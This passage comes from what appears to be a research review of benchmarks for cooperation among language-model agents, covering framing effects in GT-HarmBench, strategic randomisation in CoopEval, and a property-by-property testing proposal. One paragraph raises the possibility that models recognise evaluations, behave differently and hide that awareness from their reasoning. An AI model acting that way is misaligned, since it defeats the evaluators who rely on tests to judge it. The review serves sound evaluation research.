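Some of these results support Tilli's earlier warning, in a piece for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that apparent cooperation may be strategic incompetence. In *CoopEval*, for example, Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o identified one action as best whatever the others did, but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. The trusting players in *Welfare Diplomacy* may be another example, since their peacefulness gave them high welfare scores but they couldn't respond when attacked.

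Tilli also worries that results depend on how a tester describes the game. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *GT-HarmBench*. They turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories with the structure of simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Fifteen models, each playing against itself, reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 reached it 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time.

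When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of choices that maximised total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. A tester could therefore judge many of these models cooperative or selfish depending on how the test is worded.

But the last result also weakens the case that the models were incompetent, because most of them could evidently find the selfish move, at least when they saw the payoffs in a bare table. Their cooperation in the stories is probably a propensity that the context brings out, and a tester would need further evidence to count it as either a skill or a mistake.

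Two further objections apply to language models: the classic games appear in their training data, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. Cobben and colleagues found signs of such awareness in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled, but a model could notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Tilli's alternative is to test separate properties. Researchers would measure how far an agent has a property, such as the ability to judge whether others are trustworthy, and study how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. The suggested properties fall into five groups: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, handling of social norms, and strategic skill. Testing one property at a time lets researchers use many different tasks, some of which a model may find hard to recognise as tests. They would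 then use full simulations to check whether the measured properties predict what happens.

In the Concordia analysis, Smith and colleagues estimated each agent's separate abilities from the pattern of results across scenarios. They found that persuasion was the main ability distinguishing the best agents from the baseline, and that the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates are a step towards the independent test of each ability that Tilli demands, but they don't meet that demand because they come from the overall scores.

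The proposal also faces two difficulties. Some properties appear only between agents, as *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* acknowledges. Testing a single Sonnet 5 agent would probably not reveal that most of its copies do nothing in a team of sixteen. The proposal's second step also requires researchers to choose which outcome matters. Skill at persuasion may raise a user's payoff while leaving the total unchanged, so researchers would have to decide whether to study its effect on the user's payoff or on the total.

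### Scoring the same agents both ways

No published study seems to have scored the same agents under both definitions and compared their rankings, which would be the simplest way to find out how much the choice of definition matters. The benchmarks compare as follows.

| Benchmark | What each agent aims for | Score | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Welfare Diplomacy* | Its own points | Product of all players' points, plus exploitability | Welfare |
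| Melting Pot 2.0 | Left to the developer | Average reward of the tested agents | Constrained-goal, without κ |
| Concordia | Its own goals | Own return (in the protocol, share of players cooperating) | Constrained-goal, with κ in the choice of games |
| *CoopEval* | Its own points | Own average payoff | Constrained-goal, without κ |
| *GT-HarmBench* | A role in a story | How often the outcome maximises total payoff | Welfare |
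| *Worse Together* | One user's request | Result for the group | Welfare |

*GT-HarmBench* comes close, because it reports how often each model's choices maximise total payoff and how often they form a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium rate shows only whether play is stable, not how much the agent earned or whether it behaved acceptably. When Cobben and colleagues also paired different models with each other, the rate of welfare-maximising outcomes was 6 percentage points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. This suggests that a model's results with itself don't reliably predict its results with others.

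Lee's pricing experiment comes closer, because it reported both the sellers' joint profit and each model's own profit. But it had no condition κ, and the joint profit left out the buyers.

Tewolde and colleagues published the payoffs for every pairing of models in *CoopEval*, so a tester could calculate each model's W. The tester would also need to choose a κ, such as a ban on taking more than an equal share, and exclude the models that broke it. The comparison would be rough, because *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points, and a low W could mean that a model was following this instruction well. For a fair comparison, a tester would have to run the same models twice with the same co-players, telling them to maximise everyone's welfare in one set of games and to serve their own user within κ in the other.
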